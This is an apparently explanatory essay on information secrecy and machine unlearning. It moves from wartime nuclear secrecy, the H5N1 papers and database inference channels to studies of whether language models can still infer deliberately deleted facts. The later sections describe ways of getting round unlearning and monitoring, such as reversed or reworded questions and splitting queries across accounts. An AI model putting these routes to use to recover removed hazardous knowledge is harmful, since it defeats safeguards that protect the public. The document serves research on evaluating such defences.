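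One of the papers they withheld reported a measurement showing that a common material was well suited to building reactors. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and ignored the material for the rest of the war. Quist thinks their programme might have gone very differently if they had seen the American figure. The German scientists were capable specialists who knew the surrounding science, but they could not have worked out the correct measurement from textbooks. Much hazardous knowledge may also have to be discovered by experiment, so a model or a person may find it much harder to reconstruct than a family relationship or a logical consequence.

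The same episode also shows how withholding can fail. The physicist Louis Turner held back a paper that might have pointed German scientists to another route to a bomb, but a journal soon published a report from Berkeley containing a clue to the same idea. Some British scientists were so annoyed that their embassy protested. A Soviet physicist noticed that American journals had almost stopped publishing on the atomic nucleus, and concluded that the United States had made the subject secret.

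### The H5N1 papers

In the influenza dispute, the researchers already had a working result, and the authorities were deciding whether to let them publish the details. H5N1 is a bird flu virus that did not spread between people. It had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, although some scientists thought mild cases had gone uncounted. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in the United States and Japan each reported versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in influenza research.

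Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, reviewed both. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board could not legally block publication or order changes. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals publish the papers without certain details. Officials said they wanted to stop people "who would seek to do harm" from repeating the experiments, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. Selected researchers would still receive the full methods, as *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* describes. In 2005, by contrast, the board had quickly supported publication of work that recreated the 1918 influenza virus, according to *Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley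 and Fye, 2014).

Influenza laboratories around the world already knew that the experiment could succeed, because Fouchier had described his result at a conference in September. The proposed redaction would have protected the methods only from readers who could not work them out, and influenza specialists were the most likely to work them out.

The evidence on whether they could have done so is mixed. Two teams had reached similar results at about the same time, which suggests that other specialists might have reached them too from what the field already knew. But both teams were experienced and well equipped, and they got their results through experiments, not by deducing the missing details from papers. Another team might have needed similar resources. A poorly trained group without a good laboratory might have failed even with the full text.

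In February 2012, after a meeting at the World Health Organization, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The board reviewed revised manuscripts with additional data and reversed its advice, partly because it now considered the research less dangerous. Ken Berns, a board member, gave a more practical reason in *One Study, Two Paths*: nobody had a good international system for passing the details to the people who needed them, and no agency wanted to run one. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May. Because the board gave up on redaction for these reasons, its reversal doesn't show whether specialists could have filled the gap.

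The US Congress later considered stricter controls. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013) listed options such as reviewing papers before publication and licensing the researchers allowed to see the results, but warned that all of them might reduce the number and quality of studies. A developer who wants to offer vetted biologists a more knowledgeable version of a model faces a similar access problem, but can control who logs in.

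### Skills that nobody has written down

All three cases involve information that someone could write down. In a 1995 article in the *American Journal of Sociology*, the technology scholars Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that such information leaves out much of what weapon designers know. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and copy, from tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". A baker's feel for when dough is ready is tacit. She acquired it by handling dough, and an apprentice learns it by working beside her.

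MacKenzie and Spinardi's main example is the Manhattan Project. In an article for The Independent, they recount that its physicists at first thought producing the nuclear material would be the difficult part. Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that technological skill mattered as much as nuclear physics.

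If they are right, a country can lose the ability to make a weapon even though every document survives, because the people with the skills retire and nobody replaces them. This is the "uninvention" in their article's title. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) lists the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament harder to reverse. Others have doubted that anyone can erase the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons. A writer named Ford, quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back*, responds that even a country that once had such weapons could find it "terribly hard to re-learn" how to design them after a long break.

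The Nth Country Experiment seems to be strong evidence against the tacit-knowledge argument, since its physicists had never worked on weapons and had no experienced designers to teach them. One reply is that they only produced a design, and much tacit skill is needed for making and testing things. Frank, who edited the official report on the experiment, told officials that stolen blueprints might give another country some basic facts, but that most technical people would consider understanding much harder to transfer.

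But Los Alamos may also be a misleading guide to how much skill is needed. Its staff were doing everything for the first time and did not know whether a bomb was possible. People who come later can read what earlier workers wrote down, as the Livermore physicists did. MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge covers both knowledge that nobody can put into words and knowledge that nobody has yet written down. The second kind shrinks whenever someone publishes a detailed protocol or records a demonstration on video.

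In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in a CIA journal, Michael Dennis asks how essential tacit knowledge is to the spread of nuclear weapons. Knowledge of any kind is only part of what a country needs to build them. His incomplete list of requirements includes nuclear material, several kinds of specialist, computing power, processing plants, money and institutions that can manage a large construction project.

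Tacit knowledge therefore limits what someone could do with a correct idea from a language model. But it limits the user of an unfiltered model too, so it is not enough evidence that removing knowledge works. It may still help a developer decide what to remove, because a general principle is usually easy to reconstruct from a textbook, but practical advice that someone wrote down after years of failed attempts is not. Deleting that advice could slow people down even if the model can still reach the principle. Tacit knowledge is less of a barrier in computer security than in weapons or biology, because a person can run a program and see at once whether it works, so the step from a usable plan to a working result may be very small.

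### Born secret and AI models

If the law can classify a fact that someone derives independently, it may also apply to one that a model derives. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Zhang and Henderson think a model that gave instructions for building a nuclear bomb might well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it had put the answer together from public sources. They base this largely on the *Progressive* case. They also mention John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper from public information in 1976 and whose work the government also classified.

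Zhang and Henderson distinguish between models that anyone can download and models that a company runs on its own computers. They suggest that if the public can retrieve restricted information from a downloadable model, the model itself, or at least the weights responsible, might be born secret from the moment training put the information there. A company that keeps its model private can filter what comes out, and in that case perhaps only the answers would be secret.

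This leaves the awkward in-between case of a model that holds only the supporting facts but produces the secret when someone asks it to reason. Zhang and Henderson recognise a version of this problem. They want government evaluations to cover AI systems that could reconstruct nuclear secrets by doing research with tools, and they ask when a synthesis by such a system becomes classified. In one area of nuclear research, the Department of Energy keeps work unclassified until it shows a reasonable potential for practical results. A similar rule for models would have to distinguish a correct idea from a usable plan.

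The Act punishes anyone who communicates Restricted Data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that others will use the data to do so. In Zhang and Henderson's reading of the *Progressive* case, Judge Warren largely took that belief for granted once he had found the information dangerous. They argue that AI companies could be in a weaker position than the magazine, since some have publicly warned that their models might soon pose nuclear and other serious risks.

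A developer also could not simply test whether a model can reconstruct a nuclear secret, because a successful answer might itself be Restricted Data. Livermore dealt with this by giving its physicists security clearances in advance. Zhang and Henderson want the government to issue clear thresholds and guidance on testing, because private conversations with officials may work for a few large laboratories but not for the smaller developers who will face the same problem later.

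No higher court has decided whether the born-secret rule is compatible with the constitutional protection of free speech, because the government dropped the *Progressive* case before one could. Parker treats Warren's opinion as a continuing precedent, while Zhang and Henderson note that it is not binding. The rule covers only nuclear information, so a model that reconstructed something dangerous in biology or computer security would fall outside it. Quist knew of no other American statute that set up a programme to restrict the spread of information.

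Zhang and Henderson end by doubting whether restricting information is the right approach at all. They suggest that if ordinary people have models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps concentrate on the later steps needed to use that information. For nuclear weapons, that could mean guarding the nuclear material, which the Livermore physicists would still have needed after they finished their design.

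## Why databases leak what they withhold

Officials and judges mostly guessed at what a capable reader could work out from harmless facts. From the 1970s on, computer scientists studied the same problem in databases, where they could state it precisely and sometimes prove results. They found that a database can answer every question correctly, show nobody a forbidden record, and still let a user calculate a protected figure.

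Suppose a company has five employees, four men and one woman. Its payroll database hides individual salaries but answers questions about totals. A user asks what all five employees earn together and gets 310,000. The user then asks what the four men earn together and gets 240,000.

$$310{,}000-240{,}000=70{,}000$$

The woman therefore earns 70,000, although neither answer reveals her salary by itself. Database researchers call such a route from permitted to protected data an inference channel.

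A ban on questions about small groups would not have prevented this leak, since both questions covered at least four people. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork gives a medical example in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*. A user asks how many people in a database have the sickle cell trait, then how many people not named X have it, and the difference reveals X's status. Encrypting the records would not help either, because the leak comes from the database working correctly. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton had shown in *Secure Databases* (1979) how published group totals can reveal individual donations. They concluded that access controls that kept no record of what they had already released were unsuited to this problem.

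### Aggregation and inference

Much of the later research concerned multilevel secure databases, which armed forces and intelligence agencies wanted. People with different security clearances share such a database, and each sees only the data that their clearance allows. *NCSC Technical Report*, a survey by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, distinguishes two ways in which permitted data can cause trouble.

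Aggregation occurs when a collection is more sensitive than any item in it, as in classification by compilation. The standard example is an intelligence agency's telephone directory, in which each entry is unclassified but the whole book is secret. Inference occurs when a user deduces a protected item from permitted data, as in the payroll example.

Researchers distinguished inference from aggregation partly because inference is a weakness in a system, while aggregation is a kind of rule that officials adopt, often to guard against an inference they have not spelled out. Ashby and colleagues ask what the secret directory is meant to protect, which could be the size of the agency, the size of one office, or the names of people with special skills. Until someone decides, a designer cannot tell how many entries a user may safely see. At a 1991 workshop, Victoria Ashby described Army guidance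 that treated more than five records as secret but not a smaller number. Some participants answered that officials should protect what a reader could infer from the records, rather than the set of records itself. Quist had made much the same complaint about lists of missile silos.

The remedies also differ, much as they do for associations and compilations in secrecy law. A designer can put the link between names and salaries in a separate table and restrict access to it, but Ashby and colleagues found no effective way to enforce a limit on quantity.

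Researchers never entirely settled the boundary between aggregation and inference. In his workshop overview in Burns (1993), *Research Directions in Database Security IV*, Sushil Jajodia counts aggregation as a form of inference.

Inference channels also vary in strength. Researchers at SRI International described three kinds. In a deductive channel, the permitted data prove the protected item, as the two payroll totals do. In an abductive channel, the user must add an assumption to complete the proof. For example, someone who sees only the total of 310,000 must know or guess what the men earn. In a probabilistic channel, the data make the protected item more likely than the designer is willing to accept, for instance if the woman's job grade suggests that she earns between 65,000 and 75,000.

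In a paper in Burns's volume, Thomas Garvey, Teresa Lunt and Mark Stickel of SRI proposed scoring abductive channels by difficulty. Each step of reasoning raises the score, and so does each assumption, with more added for facts the user is unlikely to know. A designer could then close the easy channels and tolerate the difficult ones.

### The defences and their weaknesses

The most direct defence is to restrict some of the supporting data. For example, the company could hide the men's total so that nobody can do the subtraction. But honest users would lose that figure too, and sometimes the designer can't restrict the data because they are already public or the law requires their publication. Restricting one item can also open a new inference channel, as Ashby and colleagues note. Even when a designer knows which items depend on which, finding the restrictions that keep the most data available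 can be NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. At the extreme, the company could restrict everything and then clear every employee to see it. This would prevent unauthorised inference, but only because every employee would be authorised to see all the data.

The designer must also find the channels first. SRI built a program called DISSECT that looked for two tables joined both by a secret link and by a chain of less secret ones. In the earlier family example, the secret link would be that Ruth is Daniel's grandmother, and the open chain would run from Ruth to Miriam to Daniel. DISSECT could find such chains because the designer had declared what each table contained and how the tables were connected. A person still had to judge whether the chain revealed the secret.

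The database can keep a history of each user's questions instead of restricting the data in advance. After answering the question about all five employees, it would refuse the one about the four men. This works against a single user whose only source of information is the database. It fails if two users each ask one question and compare answers, and it becomes cumbersome as the history grows. Dwork adds that checking every new question against all the earlier ones is computationally infeasible in general.

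A refusal can also give away the answer. Suppose a user has learned from the database that two of the men earn 120,000 together, and the database refuses any question whose answer would reveal a particular person's salary. The user asks for the higher of the two salaries. If the men earn 70,000 and 50,000, the database can answer "70,000", because the user will not know which man earns it. If they earn the same, the answer "60,000" would reveal both salaries, so the database refuses. It refuses only in that case, so the user now knows that each man earns 60,000. The designer could prevent this by having the database refuse whenever any possible answer would reveal a salary, even if the true answer would not, but the database would then refuse many questions it could have answered safely.

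Databases that accept new records have a similar problem. If a user with a low clearance tries to enter a flight numbered 217 and the database rejects it because a secret flight already has that number, the user learns that the secret flight exists. To avoid this, designers let both records exist and show the secret one only to users with a high enough clearance. They can also put a cover story in the record that other users see. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command, for example, was building a system that needed to show some users a false destination for a mission.

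A cover story has to agree with everything else the user can see. If the payroll lists the woman's salary as 60,000, the user can tell from the two totals that the figure is false. In Jajodia's example, the fuel a plane needs partly reveals its secret destination, so a false destination would have to match the fuel order. False entries also mislead honest users, who may make decisions based on them.

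Statistical agencies use a milder form of false data. Ashby and colleagues describe how the US Census Bureau prepared public files by releasing only a sample of its records, removing names and extreme cases, and rounding figures or even inserting bogus records. This worked well for fixed files, but they warned that it was much harder in a database that people constantly update and query.

Adding a random error to each answer has its own weaknesses. If the database draws a new error every time, a user can repeat the question and average out the errors. If it stores its first answer and repeats it, the user can reword the question to get a new error, because in a sufficiently rich query language no program can always tell whether two questions mean the same thing.

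Dwork also gives a short proof that small errors cannot protect a database that answers enough questions. Suppose the database holds one sensitive yes-or-no entry per person and every count it gives is within *E* of the truth. An attacker asks for the number of "yes" entries in every possible group of people. The attacker then discards every possible database whose count for at least one group differs from the answer by more than *E*. This never rules out the real database, so at least one candidate remains.

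Among the people whose true entry is "no", the true count is zero. The answer for this group is within *E* of zero and also within *E* of the candidate's count, so the candidate has at most 2*E* wrong entries in the group. The same argument applies to the people whose true entry is "yes", so the candidate is wrong about at most 4*E* people altogether. In a database of 1,000 people with errors of up to two, the attacker gets at least 992 entries right. Nobody could ask about every possible group drawn from 1,000 people, but Dwork cites later versions of the attack that need far fewer questions when the errors are small compared with the square root of the number of people.

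### Thuraisingham's result

Since each defence stops some channels and misses others, a designer might want a program that checks a database for all of them. Thuraisingham recalls in *Data Mining, National Security, Privacy and Civil Liberties* that her work in 1990 proved the general inference problem unsolvable. Unsolvable here means that no single program can correctly determine, for every database and every set of rules for drawing conclusions from it, whether a user can infer something forbidden.

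Whether a program can always tell if a deductive channel exists depends on how expressive those rules can be. Garvey, Lunt and Stickel point out that a program can always do this, although it may take a very long time, if the data and rules fit propositional logic, which combines fixed true-or-false statements with words such as "and", "not" and "if". In first-order logic, rules can also cover everything of a certain kind, as in "every parent is older than their child", and no program can settle every case.

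No checker can always determine whether a database with first-order rules has an inference channel, because those rules can describe, step by step, how any computer program runs. A designer could make the protected item the statement that a certain program eventually stops. A perfect checker could then determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. A checker can still search through all possible derivations one after another. It will eventually find a channel if one exists, but the search may never end if none does, so it cannot always certify that a database is safe.

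The theorem rules out only a checking method that works in every case. A particular database may not leak, and it may still be possible to check it. For a payroll of five people, for example, a short program can try every combination of permitted totals.

Ashby and colleagues give a different reason why no general solution exists: a database system cannot take account of what people already know or how they reason. Many researchers avoided this difficulty by making a closed-world assumption, that the database contains everything a user reasons from and everything they conclude. Jajodia thought this at least made the problem manageable, but it is unrealistic. The four men can compare payslips and learn that they earn 240,000 together without querying the database. Once the company publishes the total of 310,000, they can work out the woman's salary.

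### Dalenius's ideal and Dwork's proof

In 1977 the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a standard that takes outside knowledge into account: a statistical database should reveal nothing about a person that could not be learned without it. The standard counts only what the database adds, so revealing a salary that someone has already published online does not violate it.

In *Differential Privacy* (2006), Dwork proved that no useful database can meet this standard against every possible piece of outside knowledge. She developed the proof with Moni Naor, according to *Cynthia Dwork and a Brilliant Idea* (2015).

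In Dwork's best-known illustration, Turing's height is a secret, and a database gives the average heights of various groups of people, which are not available anywhere else. Someone who knows only that Turing is two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman can work out his height by looking up that average. This works even if the database contains no data on Turing or any other man. The Turing example comes from a later article by Dwork. The 2006 paper used the American radio presenter Terry Gross, who was two inches shorter than the same average.

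The proof shows how to construct such a hint for almost any secret. Suppose the secret is the digit 4, and the database will give its users the digit 7, which nobody else can predict. Somebody who knows both digits adds them to get 11 and publishes only the last digit, 1. People without the database learn nothing from the 1, because the secret could still be any digit. A user of the database can work out that the secret is 4, because that is the only digit that can be added to 7 to give a number ending in 1.

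In the general version, *y* is the secret, written as a string of bits, and *w* is the set of useful answers that the database provides. Those answers may be partly predictable, so Dwork uses a randomness extractor, a function that turns *w* and a random seed *s* into a string *r* that looks completely random and is as long as the secret. The hint *z* is then

$$z=(s,\;y\oplus r),\qquad r=\mathrm{Ext}(w,s)$$

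The symbol ⊕ works like the addition in the digit example. It combines two strings bit by bit, and combining the result with *r* again restores *y*. A database user who knows *w* can calculate *r* and recover the secret, but the hint looks like noise to anyone else. If the database adds small errors to its answers, a different kind of extractor can still produce the same *r* from slightly different copies of *w*.

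The proof requires the database to be useful, meaning that its answers contain enough information that users could not have predicted. It also requires that a secret of suitable length almost always exists, and that the database protects this secret reasonably well from people who have no hint, since otherwise there would be no privacy to lose. Under these conditions, someone with the hint almost always learns the secret if they also have the database, and almost never learns it without the database.

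This is a worst-case result, because the person who constructs the hint must already know the secret and what the database will reveal. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, describe their attacker as "arguably contrived" and warn readers not to give up on limiting disclosure. They conclude that the obstacle is "usefulness itself", because any useful answer can also be the missing part of somebody's calculation.

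Dwork therefore proposed a weaker standard, differential privacy, which limits how much difference one person's record can make. Let *D* and *D′* be databases that are identical except for one record, and let *K* be a procedure that produces answers with some randomness. For every set *S* of possible outputs, the procedure must satisfy

$$\Pr[K(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[K(D')\in S]$$

Differential privacy makes any given output almost equally likely with or without a particular record when its privacy parameter, ε, is small. It would not keep Turing's height secret, because his record was never in the database. The strict definition of unlearning has the same limit, since it also permits any conclusion the remaining data support.

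### From databases to language models

Ashby and colleagues observe that an inference works equally well whether or not the deduced item was ever in the database. Likewise, a fact can be deduced from the other information in a language model equally well whether or not that fact was ever in its training data.

Dwork's theorem applies in a weaker sense. A developer cannot promise that, whatever a person already knows, a useful model won't help them learn a secret. But whoever constructed the hint would already have to know the secret and could tell the user directly, so the theorem is poor evidence that ordinary users will reconstruct weapons knowledge from a filtered model. Leaks like the one in the payroll are a more realistic concern, because they require no accomplice, only facts that the developer had good reasons to keep.

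Other parts of the database research depend on a designer who can list every record, mark which ones a user may see, and declare the links that a program such as DISSECT searches. A model's developer has no such list of what the model knows or of how those facts are linked.

A model also has no fixed set of rules for drawing conclusions. It may reach one by deduction, another by analogy and a third by a rule of thumb. Thuraisingham's result concerns databases with stated rules, so it does not apply directly to models. There are too many possible prompts for a developer to test them all in practice, although this is possible in principle if the model accepts and produces only a limited amount of text, because the number of prompts is then finite.

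The most important difference is that a model can do the reasoning itself. The payroll database gave out two totals, and the user had to notice that subtracting one from the other would reveal a salary. The closed-world assumption left out common knowledge, common sense and specialist expertise because these were in the user's head, but a language model has learned a good deal of all three. Garvey, Lunt and Stickel assigned a higher cost to an assumption that a user was unlikely to know, but the cost of a fact from an advanced textbook may be almost zero, even for a novice, if the model has already learned it.

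This also makes tracking users' questions a weaker defence. A company that runs a model on its own computers can log what each user asks, but users can split their questions among several accounts, and nobody can log the questions people ask a model they have downloaded. In the payroll example, the history contained two questions that looked suspicious together. If a model has learned both totals and someone asks what the woman earns, it can subtract one from the other while producing its answer, and the log will contain only one question.

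## When a deleted fact follows from the facts that remain

Deleting the woman's salary from that payroll model would achieve little if the model kept both totals. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem using family relationships, which follow rules simple enough to write down. It examines which other facts a developer would have to delete along with the target, and whether existing unlearning methods delete them.

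In the paper's main example, a developer deletes the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model still contains the facts that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier. Anyone who gets both facts out of the model can infer the deleted one.

### Deductive closure and deep unlearning

Wu and colleagues write each fact as a triple, so that (Camila, child, Wyatt) means that Camila's child is Wyatt. A rule derives a new triple from existing ones:

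$$(X,\text{husband},Z)\;\wedge\;(Y,\text{father},Z)\;\rightarrow\;(X,\text{child},Y)$$

The letters stand for any people. If X's husband is Z, and Y's father is also Z, then X's child is Y.

Let *K* be the set of facts a model knows and *R* the set of rules. The deductive closure, written Ω(*K*, *R*), is the smallest set that contains *K* and everything the rules can derive from it. To build it, a program applies every rule to the known facts, adds the conclusions, and repeats until nothing new appears. The process always ends when the number of people and relationships is finite. A program can therefore check whether a deleted fact about a family follows from the facts that remain, even though no program can do this for every possible database.

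Now let *U* be the set of facts that disappear when a developer applies some unlearning method to a target fact *k*. The method has deeply unlearned *k* if

$$k\notin\Omega(K\setminus U,\;R)$$

This means nobody can derive the target fact from the remaining facts using those rules. If the model has lost the target fact but it still follows from the remaining facts, the unlearning was superficial.

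Deleting everything the model knows would also satisfy the definition, so Wu and colleagues define a minimal deep unlearning set. Deleting the whole set prevents the model from deducing the target, but deleting only part of it does not. Camila's family has two such sets, so the developer can delete the target along with either the fact about Camila's husband or the fact about Wyatt's father. The definition does not favour either set.

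A model trained on ordinary text about this family will probably have learned the same facts in reverse too. Suppose it has also learned "Wyatt's mother is Camila", "Xavier's wife is Camila" and "Xavier's child is Wyatt", and that the rules allow anyone to reverse a relationship. Reversing "Wyatt's mother is Camila" gives the target in one step, so the developer must always delete that fact. The developer must also delete either both versions of the marriage or both versions of Xavier's fatherhood, so each minimal set now contains four facts.

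Deleting only one version of each fact would not work. If the developer removes "Camila's husband is Xavier" and "Xavier's child is Wyatt", the model can recover the marriage from "Xavier's wife is Camila" and combine it with "Wyatt's father is Xavier".

More relatives create more ways to derive the target. If Wyatt has a sister, Zoe, the target also follows from "Wyatt's sister is Zoe" and "Zoe's mother is Camila". In the families that Wu and colleagues built, deeply unlearning one fact could require deleting more than ten. The keystone principle from secrecy law also implies that every derivation must lose at least one piece, but the formal version makes it possible to count the pieces.

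Finding the minimal set that best matches what a method deleted is NP-hard in general, so Wu and colleagues use a randomised shortcut. Their program picks one fact to delete from each derivation of the target. If a picked fact can itself be derived, the program does the same for that fact's derivations. Finally, it puts back any fact whose deletion was unnecessary. They repeated this with different random choices and found between 6 and 17 minimal sets for more than half of the facts they tried.

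### Recall and accuracy

Unlearning methods rarely remove exactly the facts that a developer would choose, so Wu and colleagues measure how close they come. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed. Since there may be many minimal sets, they use the one that gives the highest share:

$$\text{Recall}=\max_{U^*}\frac{|U\cap U^*|}{|U^*|}$$

Accuracy is the share of all the other facts that the model still knows, where *U*\* is now the minimal set that gave the highest recall:

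$$\text{Accuracy}=\frac{|(K\setminus U^*)\setminus U|}{|K\setminus U^*|}$$

In the six-fact version of Camila's family, suppose a method removes the target and two other facts, "Wyatt's mother is Camila" and "Camila's husband is Xavier". These include three of the four facts in one minimal set and two of the four in the other. Recall is based on the better match, so it is 0.75. The method keeps both facts outside that set, so its accuracy is 1.

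With a recall of 0.75, the target still follows from "Xavier's wife is Camila" and "Wyatt's father is Xavier". The target can be derived at any recall below 1, because a deletion that blocks every derivation must contain at least one complete minimal set. Wu and colleagues used 0.8 as their threshold for both measures, so their test of whether a fact can no longer be derived is lenient.

### The 2024 experiment

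Wu and colleagues invented 100 people across four generations, with 400 facts about their family relationships and 300 about their birth years, birthplaces and jobs. They had considered using real facts but found public collections too patchy. One listed country A as a neighbour of country B without listing B as a neighbour of A. They wrote 48 rules for the family relationships and trained four models on all 700 facts. The largest, Llama 3, had eight billion weights.

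They then chose 55 target facts, five for each of eleven relationships, and tried to delete them one at a time with four methods. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse, adjusting the weights to make the target answer less likely. Negative preference optimization does much the same but limits how far the model can drift from its original state. The other two methods train a copy of the model until it has overlearned the target, then use the difference between the copy and the original to decide what to subtract. One subtracts from the original model's weights, and the other, called Who's Harry Potter, subtracts from its next-word probabilities.

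Gradient ascent could easily remove the target fact alone, with little loss of other facts. But no method on any model reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy. The best result came from gradient ascent on the seven-billion-weight Llama 2. When its recall was at least 0.8, its accuracy averaged 0.77, so the model had lost nearly a quarter of its unrelated facts to delete one. The Who's Harry Potter method never got above 0.21 on the same measure.

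The other facts lost were mostly ones related to the deleted fact. On the two larger models, gradient ascent preserved more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships. Three of the methods did better on the larger models. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because larger models capture the connections between facts better, but four models are too few to establish this.

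These models are small and old by current standards. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that most experiments used small models, with fewer than ten billion weights. The artificial training may also affect the results. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reports that facts are easier to unlearn if the model learned them in several wordings, but that removing one fact from a longer passage is hard. A real model's training data usually contains a well-known fact in many wordings and inside longer passages, so tests on invented families could make unlearning look harder or easier than it is in real models.

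### Facts that survive in another form

A model may fail to give a fact in one form and still give it in another, although the formal definition treats a fact as either in the model or not. In an example from *Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025), a model that has forgotten that Prince William is the son of Prince Charles should also fail when the question uses Charles's full name, Charles Philip Arthur George, or when the model is asked who William's father is.

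Researchers tested 13 existing unlearning methods and found that they mostly removed the exact wording used in the unlearning. In one test, the researchers tried to delete 40 answers about invented authors from a model with seven billion weights, then reworded the questions. Depending on the method, the model still gave the correct answers an average probability of 29% to 69%, adjusted for length. A model that had never seen those facts gave them 15%, since some words in any answer are easy to guess.

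Unlearning can work less well on reversed questions than on reworded ones. In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) built a benchmark from real facts in Wikidata, a public database. They used only direct questions during unlearning, then tested the model on direct, reworded and reversed ones. Their score runs from 0, if the model's answers contain everything in the correct ones, to 1, if they have nothing in common. With negative preference optimization on Llama 3, the score was 0.635 for direct questions and 0.595 for reworded ones, but only 0.209 for reversed ones. The score for reversed questions had been 0.096 before unlearning, so most of that knowledge had survived.

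For Camila's family, this would mean that the model no longer names Wyatt as Camila's child but often still names Camila as Wyatt's mother, so anyone could recover the deleted fact in one step. The weakness varies between models. On Mistral, another small model, the same method scored 0.730 on reversed questions.

Developers also have to decide how far to follow a fact's connections. *Breaking Chains* (2024) considers the consequences of a deleted fact. For instance, a model that has forgotten who runs Tesla should be unable to name the birthplace of Tesla's chief executive. The paper leaves open how many such steps unlearning should cover, because facts are so interconnected that deletion could spread a long way. For hazardous knowledge, developers mainly need to work backward from the target to the facts that imply it.

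### Uncertain facts and a model as judge

Most inferences people make about the world are less certain than those about family relationships. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that fixed rules miss these weaker inferences. Suppose a model has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano but still knows that it has a summit crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. Those two facts make it very likely that Fuji is a volcano, but not certain, because meteorites also leave craters. Models also know some facts less firmly than others, and even a vaguely known fact can contribute to an inference.

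Wei and colleagues therefore estimated how confident the model was in each fact. They asked it whether the fact was true and measured the probabilities it gave to the answers "Yes", "No" and "Unknown". They corrected these probabilities using questions whose answers they knew. They then collected related facts that the model was reasonably sure of, following chains of up to three steps from the subject of each target fact.

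In place of rules, they used another language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, as a judge. It read the collected facts and rated from 0 to 5 how strongly they supported the target, with instructions to use nothing else it knew. If *f* is the rating before unlearning and *f′* the rating afterwards, the effectiveness of the unlearning for that target is

$$\frac{f-f'}{f}$$

A result of 1 means the target has become impossible to infer, and 0 means nothing has changed. To check the judge model, three doctoral students rated 50 of the same cases, and their ratings correlated strongly with the judge's. Where they disagreed, the students had often missed a chain of connected facts in a set of 50 to 100, or the judge had missed an inference with several steps.

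Wei and colleagues tested five unlearning methods on two models with seven and eight billion weights, using 200 real facts for each. Every method looked less effective when the judge was given the related facts as well as the target. Effectiveness fell by at least 20% in most settings and by over 30% in more than half. One method's score on Qwen2.5 fell from 0.715 to 0.516.

These figures may overstate what an ordinary user could infer, because the judge is given the deleted fact and only has to decide whether the evidence supports it. In one case, the model's confidence that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto had fallen. The model still retained the facts that the firm was known for its connection with Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the deleted fact from these two. But the firm could also have designed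 some other building for the company, so someone who did not already have the answer would only be making a reasonable guess.

### Cutting the supporting paths

Several of the same researchers later developed a way to choose which supporting facts to delete (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026, *Making LLMs Truly Forget*). They tested it on two much larger open models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and Google's Gemma4-31B, which have 27 and 31 billion weights. They used facts from the seven Harry Potter novels, which the models had probably seen in training. For example, the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings follows from the facts that Arthur is Ron's father and that he is Ginny's father. Wang and colleagues call a chain like this, linking the two names in the fact to be deleted, a supporting path.

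To find the paths, a program asks the model what it knows about Ron, notes the names in the answer, asks how each person is related to Ron, and continues from there until it reaches Ginny. The model may not mention every relevant person, so the program also looks for names in the model's internal layers, using a technique called the Jacobian lens. Adding this search raised the share of Gemma's targets with at least one usable path from 76% to 93%. Another language model then checks whether each path supports the target, and the program drops paths containing facts the first model does not know with enough confidence.

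The program next looks for the set of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks every path. It weights each fact by the model's confidence in it, on the assumption that losing firmly held knowledge does more damage. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.90 that Arthur is Ron's father, 0.70 that he is Ginny's father, 0.95 that Molly is Ron's mother and 0.60 that she is Ginny's mother. There are two paths, one through each parent. Both can be broken by deleting the parents' links to Ron, which have a total weight of 1.85, or their links to Ginny, which total 1.30. The program therefore deletes the two facts about Ginny's parents along with the target and keeps the two about Ron's.

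Computers can quickly find the cut with the lowest total weight in a network of this kind, which avoids the NP-hard search that Wu and colleagues faced. But this works only if each derivation runs in a chain from one name to another, and many do not. For example, to work out that someone is the eldest of three brothers, you need all three birth years. Weighting facts by how well the model knows them is also crude, because in a specialist field, a fact that the model knows only vaguely may be one that a legitimate researcher particularly needs.

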